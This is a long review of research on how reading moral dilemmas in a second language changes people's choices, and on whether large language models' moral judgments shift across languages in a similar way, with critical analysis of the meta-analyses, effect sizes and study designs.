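| Native language | L2 | Native-language readers | L2 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | English | 0% | 7.5% |
| English | Spanish | 28% | 44% |
| English | French | 20% | 33% |
| Spanish or English | Hebrew | 10% | 75% |
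| All groups | | 20% | 33% |

The Hebrew result comes from only 18 people. Without them, the overall figures are 21% and 31%.

In the second experiment, 725 students responded to both dilemmas. They were either native Spanish speakers who had learned English or native English speakers who had learned Spanish. In the footbridge dilemma, 18% said they would push the man when asked in their native language, and 44% when asked in their L2. The increase was similar for native English speakers (18% to 40%) and native Spanish speakers (19% to 47%), so it did not depend on which language was foreign. In the switch dilemma, 81% said they would pull the switch in their native language and 80% in their L2.

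The switch result also makes random guessing an unlikely explanation. Guessing would move any percentage towards 50%. About 81% of the L2 readers would have had to guess to raise the footbridge figure from 18% to 44%, and with that much guessing, only about 56% would have pulled the switch.

In this study, everyone in a class of 10 to 50 students used the same language, but the statistical test treated each student as independent. If the classes differed in other ways, the test overstates the evidence, although a gap of 26 points is probably too large to come from those differences alone.

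### How large is the effect?

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 97 results from 46 separate samples, with 9,672 people in total. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average answer in L2 − average answer in L1) / standard deviation of the answers

Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The overall g was 0.23. If answers follow a bell curve, this means that about 59% of L2 readers give a more utilitarian answer than the average L1 reader. The effect depended on the type of story:

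| Type of story | Results | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dilemmas | 50 | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| Impersonal dilemmas | 33 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Judgments of everyday conduct | 13 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

On the same scale, the effect was g = 0.30 in the first experiment by Costa and colleagues and 0.59 in their better-known second one. The typical effect in personal dilemmas is therefore about as large as the first and about half as large as the second.

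Zhu and colleagues conclude that language has no effect in impersonal dilemmas, but their confidence interval excludes zero. The effect appeared when people answered on a rating scale (0.27) but not when they answered yes or no (0.05). A scale can pick up a shift from "probably" to "definitely" that a yes-or-no question misses. But the rating-scale evidence is weak, because four of the eight results come from a single study by Woumans and colleagues.

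Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making depends on language*, found a smaller average effect, but they combined moral dilemmas with problems about risk, such as choosing between two treatments for a deadly disease. The average odds ratio was 1.34. The odds are the number of people who choose an option divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two languages. If 20% of people would push the man in their L1, this ratio means that about 25% would do so in their L2.

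Individual studies may give very different results. Del Maschio and colleagues calculated that 95% of similar future studies should have an odds ratio between 0.29 and 6.11. Starting again from 20% in the L1, that means about 7% to 60% in the L2. An odds ratio of 0.29 is as strong as one of 3.4 in the opposite direction, so the range should be read on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, only about 65% of future studies should find an effect in the expected direction. Del Maschio and colleagues point out that most of the range lies above 1 and expect the great majority of future studies to find the effect, which is too optimistic.

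Del Maschio and colleagues' figure of 91 experiments also overstates the evidence, because they sometimes count the same people more than once. For example, 60 people answered six dilemmas in a study by Čavar and Tytus, which they count as six experiments with 360 participants.

Publication bias could make the average effect look larger than it is, since journals may be less likely to publish studies that find nothing. Del Maschio and colleagues checked for it by plotting each result against its precision. Without bias, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the average, but none of them showed a zero or reversed effect, which is what one would expect if studies with those results had stayed unpublished. Egger's test, which checks whether the plot is lopsided, was not significant, and they take this as a sign that there was no publication bias. A non-significant result doesn't rule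 bias out, though, especially as they included only peer-reviewed articles. Zhu and colleagues did include three Chinese master's theses, whose results ranged from −0.29 to 1.18.

Sign errors in the data may also have made the effect look smaller. Zhu and colleagues list a g of −0.82 for a dilemma about killing a patient for his organs. According to the counts in Del Maschio and colleagues' table, 1 of 81 people chose the sacrifice in Korean and 22 of 80 in English, so the sign should be positive. A Swedish–French result of −0.45 seems to have the same error. Correcting both signs would raise the average for personal dilemmas by about 0.05.

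Two other meta-analyses found an effect. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi and Russo, 2021) combined 38 moral experiments and found that people using a second language more readily accepted harm that led to a better outcome. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) confirmed the effect in personal dilemmas. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, gives a more skeptical assessment, citing a meta-analysis in which even the effect for personal dilemmas was below the usual threshold for a small effect.

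The newest experiments add to the doubt. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) reports two preregistered studies, a practice that makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Language did not affect the decisions in either study, but in the first, people took longer in the L2, felt less sure of their answers and changed them more often.

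### Does the effect fade as people learn the language?

In the second experiment by Costa and colleagues, more students said they would push the man when the dilemma was in their L2. The increase was 32 percentage points among students who rated their L2 skill below average and 20 points among the rest. Meta-analyses disagree about whether the effect generally depends on proficiency. Stankovic and colleagues found a weaker effect in people who rated their L2 reading more highly, but neither Circi and Russo nor Del Maschio and colleagues found a reliable influence of proficiency.

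*Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 experiments from 11 articles. The review converted each group's average self-rated proficiency to a scale from 0 to 100%, so that 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 became 75%, and counted 70% or more as high. Using a second language had a significant effect in nearly 85% of the experiments with personal dilemmas when proficiency was intermediate, but in only about half when it was high. It rarely had an effect on impersonal dilemmas at either level.

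This difference is suggestive, but counting significant results is a crude method because small experiments can easily miss a real effect. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues also chose the 70% cut-off partly because of the pattern in these same experiments, which could exaggerate the difference.

Experiments by Dylman and Champoux-Larsson suggest that proficiency is not the only influence. They gave the footbridge dilemma to Swedish speakers in Swedish or in a language learned later. These percentages come from the counts in Del Maschio and colleagues' table:

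| L2 | Self-rated skill in the L2, out of 10 | Would push, in Swedish | Would push, in L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4.6 | 13% | 31% |
| English | 7.6 | 14% | 15% |
| Norwegian | 5.1 | 18% | 21% |

The contrast between French and English fits the idea that the effect weakens as skill increases. But the Norwegian readers rated their skill almost as low as the French readers did and showed little change. Norwegian closely resembles Swedish, and Circi and Russo found that the similarity between the two languages influences the effect. Swedes may well understand Norwegian better than their self-ratings suggest, so the effects of similarity and comprehension are hard to separate here.

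### People who grew up with both languages

Early bilinguals provide another test, since neither language is foreign to them. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, tested 52 students in Mallorca whose first language was Catalan and who had also learned Spanish in early childhood. Each student answered eight dilemmas in each language. They gave utilitarian answers 46% of the time in each language. The odds ratio was 0.96, with a confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.18, which makes a difference of more than about six points unlikely.

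In *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals*, Wong and Ng (2018) tested 86 students in Singapore who had started learning English and Mandarin before the age of three. Each student read ten dilemmas in one of the languages and rated whether they would take the proposed action, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). Average ratings didn't differ between the languages. But the more dominant a student was in the language of the test, the more strongly they preferred impersonal sacrifices to personal ones (r = 0.38). The measure of dominance combined skill, use, attitudes and learning history. The average gap between ratings for the two types of dilemma was 1.52 points in the most dominant quarter of students and 0.68 in the least dominant quarter.

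Wong and Ng propose that how dominant a language is matters more than the age at which people learn it, but their data can't separate the effect of dominance from that of the language itself. In the most dominant quarter, 20 of 21 students read the dilemmas in English, while 16 of 21 in the least dominant quarter read them in Mandarin. A difference in wording between the two versions could therefore produce the same pattern.

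Learning a language early doesn't always remove the effect. Miozzo and colleagues gave the footbridge dilemma to Italians who had also spoken Bergamasque, a regional language, since childhood. By Del Maschio and colleagues' counts, 15% of 408 people said they would push the man when asked in Italian, and 30% of 452 when asked in Bergamasque. Flexas and colleagues suggest that their own result differed because of the setting. In Mallorca, people use Catalan and Spanish at school, in the media and in daily life, whereas Italians use their regional languages mainly at home and among friends.

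### Is accepting a sacrifice the same as missing the harm?

Someone who would push the man may recognise the harm but give more weight to saving the five, as most people seem to do when they pull the switch. Wong and Ng's study of early bilinguals partly supports this. They asked students how troubled they felt after each decision, and in the footbridge dilemma, those more willing to push the man reported slightly more distress (r = 0.26). This suggests they noticed the harm, though the distress may have come from making the choice. However, Flexas and colleagues found that students who scored higher on meanness, a trait that includes lack of empathy, gave more utilitarian answers (r = 0.40), so some people who accept a sacrifice may care less about the victim. Because the choice alone can't show whether a person felt less aversion to harm or more concern for the five, researchers have developed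 methods that estimate the two separately.

To find out whether people recognise harm less well in an L2, it is better to ask them how wrong an act is. *Thinking in a Non-native Language* likewise distinguishes judgments about trolley cases from judgments of other people's transgressions. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian tested the latter in a set of experiments in 2015, and people judged transgressions less severely in their L2. In 2016, the same team studied how much weight people give to intentions and outcomes. Costa and a group of co-authors took up that question with much larger samples in 2017. Zhu and colleagues list the results, in which a positive g means a milder judgment in the L2:

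| Experiments | People in each | g |
|---|---|---|
| Geipel's team, 2015 | 48, 64 and 74 | 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 |
| Geipel's team, 2015, two pairs of stories | 78 | 0.51 and 0.04 |
| Geipel's team, 2016 | 107 and 144 | 0.17 and −0.37 |
| Costa's team, 2017 | 708 and 667 | 0.04 and 0.01 |

The large effects all come from small samples. With 48 people split evenly between two languages, the margin of error for g is about ±0.6, so the true effect behind the estimate of 0.72 could be quite small. With 708 people, the margin is about ±0.15. The 2017 experiments therefore rule out a medium-sized effect for the stories they used.

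The early results could be overestimates, but the choice of story may matter too. The same 78 people judged one pair of stories more mildly in their L2, but not the other. In a separate paper, *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found that an L2 changed judgments when the proposed act broke a social or moral norm. The studies of intentions and outcomes tested something different, so they don't directly repeat the 2015 experiments. An L2 may still affect how people judge some kinds of wrongdoing, but the evidence for a general effect is poor.

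Willingness to do something dishonest is a separate measure because it concerns participants' own conduct. Some of the experiments that Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues reviewed asked people whether they would keep the money from a lost wallet or lie on a tax return. Highly proficient bilinguals gave similar answers in both languages. These offences and many everyday transgressions are minor, so neither kind of study can show whether people would judge a serious crime less harshly in an L2 or choose a lighter punishment for it.

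## What causes the effect in people: less emotion, weaker norms or less understanding?

Using a second language seems to make people less averse to causing harm, without making them care more about saving lives. Weaker emotion and weaker access to moral rules are both plausible causes of this weaker aversion, but most experiments can't separate the two. Poor understanding probably doesn't explain the best-controlled results, but it may add to the effect in less fluent readers.

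### Four explanations

Most accounts build on dual-process theory, which divides moral thinking into fast emotional reactions, such as horror at pushing someone off a bridge, and slower reasoning, such as counting the lives at stake. On the reduced-emotion account, the horror is weaker in a second language, so the number of lives has more influence. On the increased-deliberation account, the effort of reading a second language makes people reason more.

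Geipel and colleagues propose instead that an L2 makes social and moral rules harder to bring to mind. It is also possible that people miss part of the dilemma, or can't put their objections into words. Each account predicts something different:

| Account | Concern for outcomes | Aversion to causing harm | Other signs in an L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less emotion | Same | Weaker | Less distress, which accounts for the change in choices |
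| More deliberation | Stronger | Same | Slower answers and fewer mistakes on trick questions |
| Weaker norms | Same | Weaker | Changes wherever an act breaks a rule, even a minor one |
| Less understanding | Weaker | Weaker or erratic | Mistakes on ordinary questions too |

The increased-deliberation account has the least support. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better in an L2 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In another study, people using an L2 were more likely to miss the trick in questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark. (It was Noah.)

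### Does lower distress explain the choices?

Few experiments have tested the reduced-emotion account directly. Geipel and colleagues did so after confirming the basic effect in 105 Italian students. When the footbridge dilemma was in Italian, 13% said it was appropriate to push the man, compared with 40% in English or German. In their other dilemma, the reader is driving the runaway train and can steer it towards one worker instead of five. When this dilemma was in Italian, 54% said they would steer, compared with 68% in English or German, which could be a chance difference in a sample of this size.

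In the second experiment, 152 Chinese students answered in Chinese or English, then rated how upset, worried and sad each dilemma had made them feel. In English, 22% said they would push the man, compared with 10% in Chinese, but about 57% in each language would steer the train. Average distress was 4.9 in English and 5.4 in Chinese on a scale from 1 to 7, and the gap was similar in both dilemmas. If lower distress were enough to change people's choices, it should have changed them in both dilemmas.

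The students found the train dilemma slightly more distressing than the footbridge one, so it was not obviously less emotional. This weakens one possible defence of the account, that emotion matters only in the footbridge dilemma because people decide about the train by counting lives.

Geipel and colleagues also ran a mediation test, which estimates how much of the language effect passes through distress. It multiplies the change in distress between languages by the effect of distress on judgment among people who read in the same language. English raised the average rating for pushing the man by 1.41 points on a 7-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory". The estimated contribution of distress was close to zero (95% confidence interval −0.085 to 0.109), and even the top of that range is less than 8% of the total effect. For a half-point drop in distress to explain the whole effect, each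 point of distress would have to lower the rating by about 2.8 points.

This is good evidence that the distress people reported did not drive their judgments, but it is weaker evidence about emotion in general, because the students rated their feelings after deciding. The ratings may partly reflect relief or guilt about the answer, and they may miss a flash of horror before it.

### Rules against pushing people and keeping wallets

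In their third experiment, Geipel and colleagues gave 72 German-speaking students two more dilemmas. English made the students more accepting of keeping the cash from a rich person's lost wallet, which is not a very emotional dilemma. English had no reliable effect in a highly emotional one, in which a parent must smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding a group of villagers.

Geipel and colleagues explain this with norms. Familiar rules forbid pushing people and keeping lost wallets, but no rule forbids flipping a switch. Parents teach children most such rules as bans on particular acts, usually in their first language, and people may recall the rules more easily in the language they learned them in. They suggest that the baby dilemma is an exception because the soldiers would kill the baby anyway.

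The results don't support such a sharp distinction. English raised the average rating by 0.52 points for the wallet, 0.51 for the footbridge, 0.45 for the baby and 0.20 for the train. The wallet and baby results differ by just 0.07 points, although only the wallet result was statistically significant. A test of all four dilemmas found no reliable variation in the language effect.

A later study also found a clear effect for the baby. For *What language does your heart speak?* (2023), Kyriakou and Mavrou gave unrealistic dilemmas to 141 Spanish speakers and 123 Greek Cypriots, and more realistic ones to another 160 Spanish speakers. The L2 was always English. The table shows how many people chose the sacrifice or, in the realistic dilemmas, the selfish option:

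| Choice | Readers | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smother the baby | Spanish speakers | 21% | 46% |
| Smother the baby | Greek Cypriots | 15% | 21% |
| Give up one child to save the other | Spanish speakers | 24% | 52% |
| Give up one child to save the other | Greek Cypriots | 28% | 26% |
| Stay silent about a friend's crime | Spanish speakers | 6% | 38% |
| Hide one's own infidelity | Spanish speakers | 48% | 53% |

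The friend's crime is the most revealing case because staying silent does not produce a better outcome overall. It protects the friend at the expense of an innocent stranger who stands accused. A weaker sense of duty could explain why more people would stay silent in English, but greater concern for outcomes can't. Weaker norms explain the infidelity case less well, because hiding the truth there also breaks a rule, yet language made little difference.

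Greek Cypriots hear and use English much more in daily life than the other group does, and Kyriakou and Mavrou think this is why language had little effect on them. The two groups rated their English reading ability about equally, so a difference in comprehension is a less likely reason.

Kyriakou and Mavrou found no evidence that emotion explained the language effect, but their measure was crude. They asked people whether they had felt any emotion, so horror and slight unease both counted as a yes. In the realistic dilemmas, fewer people reported an emotion in English, and the estimated effect of language on choice through emotion narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). An earlier study by Kyriakou, Foucart and Mavrou found that emotion helped to explain the language effect.

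### Less aversion to harm or more concern for outcomes?

A technique called process dissociation separately estimates people's concern about causing harm and their concern about outcomes. These concerns conflict in dilemmas about killing one person to save five. The technique adds dilemmas in which causing harm wouldn't lead to a better outcome, such as killing one person to spare five a mild injury, so both concerns count against killing.

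The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. When they don't, they refuse to cause harm with probability D, and otherwise accept it. This gives two formulas:

U = refusal rate when five would be hurt − refusal rate when five would die

D = refusal rate when five would die / (1 − U)

The table applies them to an invented reader:

| | Refuses when five would be hurt | Refuses when five would die | U | D |
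|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the L1 | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| L2, less aversion to harm | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| L2, more concern for outcomes | 92% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| L2, less of both | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Either less aversion to harm or more concern for outcomes lowers refusals in the ordinary dilemma from 60% to 50%. Only people's answers to the mild-injury version distinguish the two explanations. If aversion to harm and concern for outcomes both weaken, refusals in the ordinary dilemma may not change.

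Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Thinking More or Feeling Less?*, used this method in six experiments with nearly 1,300 native speakers of German, English or Spanish. On average, D was 0.24 standard deviations lower in the L2. U was also lower, by 0.25 standard deviations on average, although the drop was reliable in only three of the experiments. The increased-deliberation account predicts that U should rise. Muda, Niszczota and colleagues (2018), in *Reading dilemmas in a foreign language reduces both deontological and utilitarian response tendencies*, also found that both concerns were weaker.

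In the ordinary dilemmas, Hayakawa and colleagues' participants were no more willing to accept the sacrifice in their L2, because the two drops cancelled out (last row of the table). The experiments did not reproduce the footbridge result, so they explain it less well than they explain how an L2 changes moral choices in general.

Hayakawa and colleagues conclude that using a second language weakens the emotional reaction to breaking moral rules. Their method doesn't establish this, because D is calculated from people's choices, not their feelings. D would also fall if people felt just as much but thought of the rule less readily.

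### Why weaker concerns can look utilitarian

In most of these dilemmas, refusing to cause harm also means doing nothing. Someone who simply dislikes intervening will therefore seem to have a strong moral objection. The CNI model, which *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews, separates these motives with three numbers between 0 and 1:

- C is sensitivity to consequences, or how far people act when the benefits exceed the costs and hold back when they don't.
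- N is sensitivity to norms, or how far they follow a rule whether it forbids an act or requires one.
- I is the general preference for inaction, where 0.5 means no preference either way.

To estimate them, researchers write each dilemma in four versions. In one, a hospital director can stop a deadly virus with a drug that will kill an infected student. In another, the choice is the same but the virus causes only stomach cramps. In the other two, the student will die unless the director lets her leave quarantine for treatment at home, which risks spreading the deadly virus in one version and the mild one in the other. The rule against killing forbids giving the drug, while the duty to help requires letting the student leave. A person who prefers to do nothing would not act in any of the four.

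The model assumes that people decide by consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N, and if they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I. The chance that someone gives the drug to stop the deadly virus is therefore

C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

If C is 0.2, N is 0.8 and I is 0.5 in someone's L1, their chance of making the utilitarian choice is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 28%. If an L2 lowers both C and N by a quarter, to 0.15 and 0.6, the chance rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 32%. The person looks more utilitarian in the L2, although they care less about consequences.

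In the cramps version, consequences count against giving the drug, so the first C disappears from the formula. The chance of giving it rises from 8% in the L1 to 17% in the L2. If people became more utilitarian in the L2, that chance would fall, because killing a student to prevent cramps does more harm than good.

Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski applied the CNI model to L2 dilemmas in 2019. *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral when judged* (Białek, Milczarski and colleagues, 2025) lists theirs among several studies in which both concerns weakened. It also suggests why the effect is larger in personal dilemmas. Suppose the urge to save the five has a strength of 8 out of 10 in both the switch and footbridge dilemmas, while aversion to harm is 8 in the switch dilemma and 10 in the footbridge dilemma. If an L2 weakens everything by 25%, the switch dilemma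 stays balanced at 6 against 6, but aversion's lead in the footbridge dilemma shrinks from 2 points (10 against 8) to 1.5 (7.5 against 6).

The paper's experiment doesn't clearly support this explanation. Białek and colleagues asked 103 native speakers of Chagga, a Tanzanian language, to judge a man who sacrificed a villager to save five others from a wildebeest stampede. People who heard the story in Swahili, their second language, rated him about 1.2 points more moral on a 10-point scale than those who heard it in Chagga. The increase did not differ reliably between direct and indirect sacrifices, though the sample was small. The experiment also didn't ask people to judge a man who refused to make the sacrifice, so they may just have judged everyone more kindly in Swahili.

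### How much do L2 readers understand?

Misunderstanding can't easily explain the first experiment by Geipel and colleagues. They also asked the students whether to take a reliable train or a bus that might make them late for a meeting. Of those who read it in Italian, 87% chose the train. If random guessing had raised the footbridge figure from 13% to 40%, only about 60% of the L2 readers would have chosen the train, but 92% did.

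Their evidence that less proficient readers are more willing to push the man is weaker than it looks, because they included people who had read in their native language and gave them all the maximum proficiency score. The correlation between proficiency and choices therefore partly reflects the difference between reading in a native and a foreign language.

Process dissociation can also mislead when readers follow the story but miss a detail. Someone who doesn't notice whether the five will die or only be hurt will give the same answer to both versions, so U will be 0. Someone who guesses throughout will have a U of 0 and a D of about 0.5. Poor comprehension can therefore look like a drop in both concerns. Russian speakers who said they understood English dilemmas better did have higher U and D scores. To guard against this problem, Hayakawa and colleagues required participants to pass a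 reading quiz and translate one of the dilemmas. Fewer than 2% of the answers were "I don't understand".

In a subtler version of the comprehension account, limited vocabulary restricts the reasons people can give. Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable*, argues that "one dies so that five live" is easy to say in any language, but explaining why nobody may use a person as a means of stopping a train takes a richer vocabulary. People who can't express an objection may drop it and decide by the number of lives saved.

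Dias Costa presents no new data, and the existing evidence is mixed. Dias Costa cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which making people think more or less hard had almost no average effect on their answers to sacrificial dilemmas. If mental effort were enough to remove moral objections, other demanding tasks should have an effect similar to that of using a foreign language. In 2025, Muda and another group of co-authors asked Polish speakers to write down all their thoughts about a risky prenatal test. Language did not detectably change the number or content of those thoughts. Dias Costa recommends a direct test, which would compare the reasons given by people who made the same choice in different languages.

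### Weaker links to the same concept

Models of bilingual memory suggest how a reader could understand a word and still respond to it less strongly. In the revised hierarchical model, which Kroll and Stewart proposed in 1994, both languages share one store of concepts. First-language words have strong links to these concepts. New second-language words connect mainly to their first-language translations, and their direct links to concepts start weak and strengthen with use. A Spanish speaker who is new to English might reach the meaning of "push" partly through "empujar".

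Psychologists dispute the details. Brysbaert and Duyck argued in 2010 that even beginners can connect L2 words directly to their meanings. But the broader idea of weaker links fits several accounts. With weaker links, a reader could understand that the man will die but feel less fear, or recall fewer memories of being told not to hurt people. They could also read more slowly but still accurately. The model doesn't predict which of these changes would affect a moral choice.

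### Less sure, but no more utilitarian

Hu and colleagues tested whether using an L2 affects how right a first answer feels, known as the feeling of rightness. English speakers who were fluent in Spanish gave an immediate answer to each dilemma and rated their certainty from 1 to 7. They then reread the dilemma and answered again, taking as long as they liked.

In the first study, which had 150 participants, certainty about the first answer was 0.37 points lower in Spanish than in English. People spent an average of 16.6 seconds on their second answer in Spanish and 9.0 seconds in English, and the odds that they changed their minds were 2.2 times as high in Spanish. Their choices were no more utilitarian in Spanish, so using a second language may prompt people to reconsider without pushing them towards a particular answer.

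The second study used process dissociation with 121 people. They again took longer in Spanish, but their certainty was about the same in both languages, and neither U nor D differed reliably. This is only weak evidence against Hayakawa and colleagues, because D was about 0.2 standard deviations lower in Spanish, close to the drop in the six earlier experiments, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. The participants had also started learning Spanish at about age seven, on average, so they were not typical of people who learn a language as teenagers.

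### What survives of each account

The evidence supports only a weak form of the increased-deliberation account. People often take longer and feel less sure in a second language, but there is little sign that they use the extra time to give more weight to the five lives.

A student who reads about the footbridge in English instead of Italian probably feels a little less upset, but it is still unclear whether that is why she would push the man. The rule against hurting people that she learned as a child may also come to mind less strongly, which would fit the results for the lost wallet and the friend's crime. These explanations are hard to separate because a child who is scolded for pushing learns the rule and the bad feeling together.

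Findings from regional languages don't fit simple versions of the emotion and norms explanations. People learn these languages at home in early childhood, when they also learn rules and emotional associations. Yet Miozzo and colleagues found that people were more willing to push the man in the footbridge dilemma when using a regional language than when using Italian, even though, as Hu and colleagues report, emotional responses were equally strong in both. People may associate Italian more with school, law and public life, and so with formal rules, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

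Limited understanding probably matters most for people who struggle with the language. They may miss who will be hurt, or know that something is wrong but be unable to say why. Fluent readers usually know that the man will die, so if they are more willing to push him, they probably give that fact less weight.

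## Do models' moral judgments and emotion signals change with language as people's do?

Models answer some moral questions differently in different languages, but the differences don't follow the pattern that psychologists found in people. The main tests don't show models accepting more sacrifices in their weaker languages, though most of these tests used dilemmas that couldn't reveal such a shift. Models have internal directions for emotion that are similar across languages, but it is unclear whether these signals are weaker in low-resource languages or whether they affect moral answers at all.

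### What a true parallel would need

Using a second language affects people's choices in the footbridge dilemma more than in the switch dilemma. To test a model for the same effect, researchers would give it the same dilemmas in many languages and check that it understood them. To show the effect, the model would have to accept more sacrifices in its weaker languages, with a larger increase in personal dilemmas, such as footbridge, than in impersonal ones, such as switch. As in the human experiments, the switch dilemma would help rule out random guessing.

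For the reduced-emotion explanation to hold, the dilemma would also have to produce a weaker emotion-like signal in the weaker language, and that weaker signal would have to account for the change in choices.

### Moral reasoning tests from 2024

In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used the Defining Issues Test, which psychologists designed to measure moral development. They gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B nine dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. For each dilemma, the model chose an answer, then ranked the four most important of 12 considerations. The considerations ranked first to fourth earn 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, but the main score counts only the points for those based on general principles such as justice. A model that ranked such considerations first and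 third would score 60.

Scores were lowest in Hindi and Swahili, and ChatGPT scored no better than chance in Hindi. That looks more like poor comprehension than weaker aversion to harm. The score also can't show whether a model favours sacrifice, because someone can defend either side of a dilemma on principle.

Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, asked whether models have a foreign-language effect. They told the same three models which value to put first, such as loyalty to a friend over professional impartiality, and checked whether the models' answers followed from that priority. A model that gives the same answer whichever value comes first is biased towards that answer. This bias was smallest in English and largest in Hindi and Swahili.

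Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the bias could also reflect poorer reasoning in those languages. Most of their dilemmas are conflicts between personal loyalties and professional or community duties, so the results provide little evidence about willingness to sacrifice someone.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, came closer to the human experiments. They described a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asked 19 models which of two groups it should save. The groups differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status or species. They used Google Translate to translate the 460 scenarios into 107 languages.

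For each language, they calculated how often a model favoured one side on each of the six traits, for example by saving the larger group. They measured the distance between these six rates and those of people in the countries where the language is spoken, drawn from 40 million answers to an earlier online experiment. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and can't exceed √6, about 2.45.

The answers varied by language. In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B always chose people over animals, but it did so less consistently in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. The distance from human answers had little to do with how many people speak a language. For the same model, the distance was 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.57 in Maltese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

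Jin and colleagues conclude that models are no worse aligned in low-resource languages. Their evidence doesn't quite show this, because they ranked languages by number of speakers, not by amount of training text.

The study also can't rule out a human-like effect. Every scenario is about where a car should go, so it resembles the switch dilemma more than the footbridge dilemma. People's choices in impersonal dilemmas like the switch barely change in a second language, so a model with the same effect as people might show almost no change between languages in this study.

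Some of the variation between languages may come from wording alone, since translating a scenario changes its wording at least as much as paraphrasing it does. When Jin and colleagues rephrased the scenarios five ways within each of 14 languages, at least four of the five versions got the same answer in only 75.9% of cases.

### Agreement with people's judgments

If models judged harm less well in weaker languages, they should also agree less with speakers of those languages. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 13 open models in six languages. One of their four datasets, UniMoral, contains judgments collected separately from speakers of each language, so English doesn't have the advantage of being the source of the answers.

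The models still agreed with people most in English, where they scored 0.75, compared with 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The score averages the F1 scores for each possible answer, and 1 would be perfect agreement.

The Hindi score is so low that a difference in values probably doesn't explain it. If people had called half the actions permissible, random guessing would score about 0.5, and giving the same answer every time would score 0.33. The models may have leaned heavily towards one answer in Hindi or often failed to give a usable one.

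The models did best in English except on judgments from Chinese speakers, where they did best in Russian. This exception is also weak evidence, because the Russian score was only 0.51. If those judgments were evenly split too, that is about as good as guessing.

Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons that Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score, gave for its answers. They had another model rate how much each explanation relied on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in five languages, but in Hindi the model relied most on duties and rules. If Hindi is one of the model's weaker languages, this is the opposite of what a human-like effect would produce.

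But the ratings are less reliable in Hindi. When an expert checked 20 explanations in each language, the average error was 0.14 in Hindi and 0.07 in English. For comparison, the leading theory in Hindi scored 0.38. An explanation may also mention duty even when the choice is to sacrifice someone.

### Reading in one language, reasoning in another

A model that judges a Chinese story differently from its English translation may have read it differently or reasoned about it differently. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated these possibilities using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They presented each story in English or Chinese and told the model to reason in English or Chinese, which gives four combinations.

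The stories were 847 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese set of moral questions. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

Nine models completed all four combinations. This invented example shows how often a model might judge that the person telling the story was in the wrong:

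| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 45% | 37% |
| Story in Chinese | 41% | 35% |

In a hypothetical example, changing the reasoning language moves the rate by 8 points for English stories and 6 for Chinese ones, an average of 7. Changing the story language moves it by 4 and 2 points, an average of 3. The actual averages were 7.16 points for reasoning language and 3.46 for story language on the Reddit set, and 6.88 and 3.34 on the Chinese set. Li and colleagues conclude that the language of the written reasoning matters about twice as much as the language of the story.

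That is true of the overall rate, but not of individual verdicts. On the Reddit set, changing the story language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. On the Chinese set, changing the story language reversed clearly more verdicts in four of the nine models.

Both findings can hold because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose changing the story's language turns 10 verdicts in 100 from "wrong" to "not wrong" and 7 from "not wrong" to "wrong". The overall rate of "wrong" verdicts moves by 3 points, although 17 verdicts have changed. If changing the reasoning language turns 12 one way and 5 the other, the rate moves by 7 points with the same number of changes. For Claude Sonnet 4, changing either language moved the overall rate by no more than 3 points, but up to 19% of verdicts changed.

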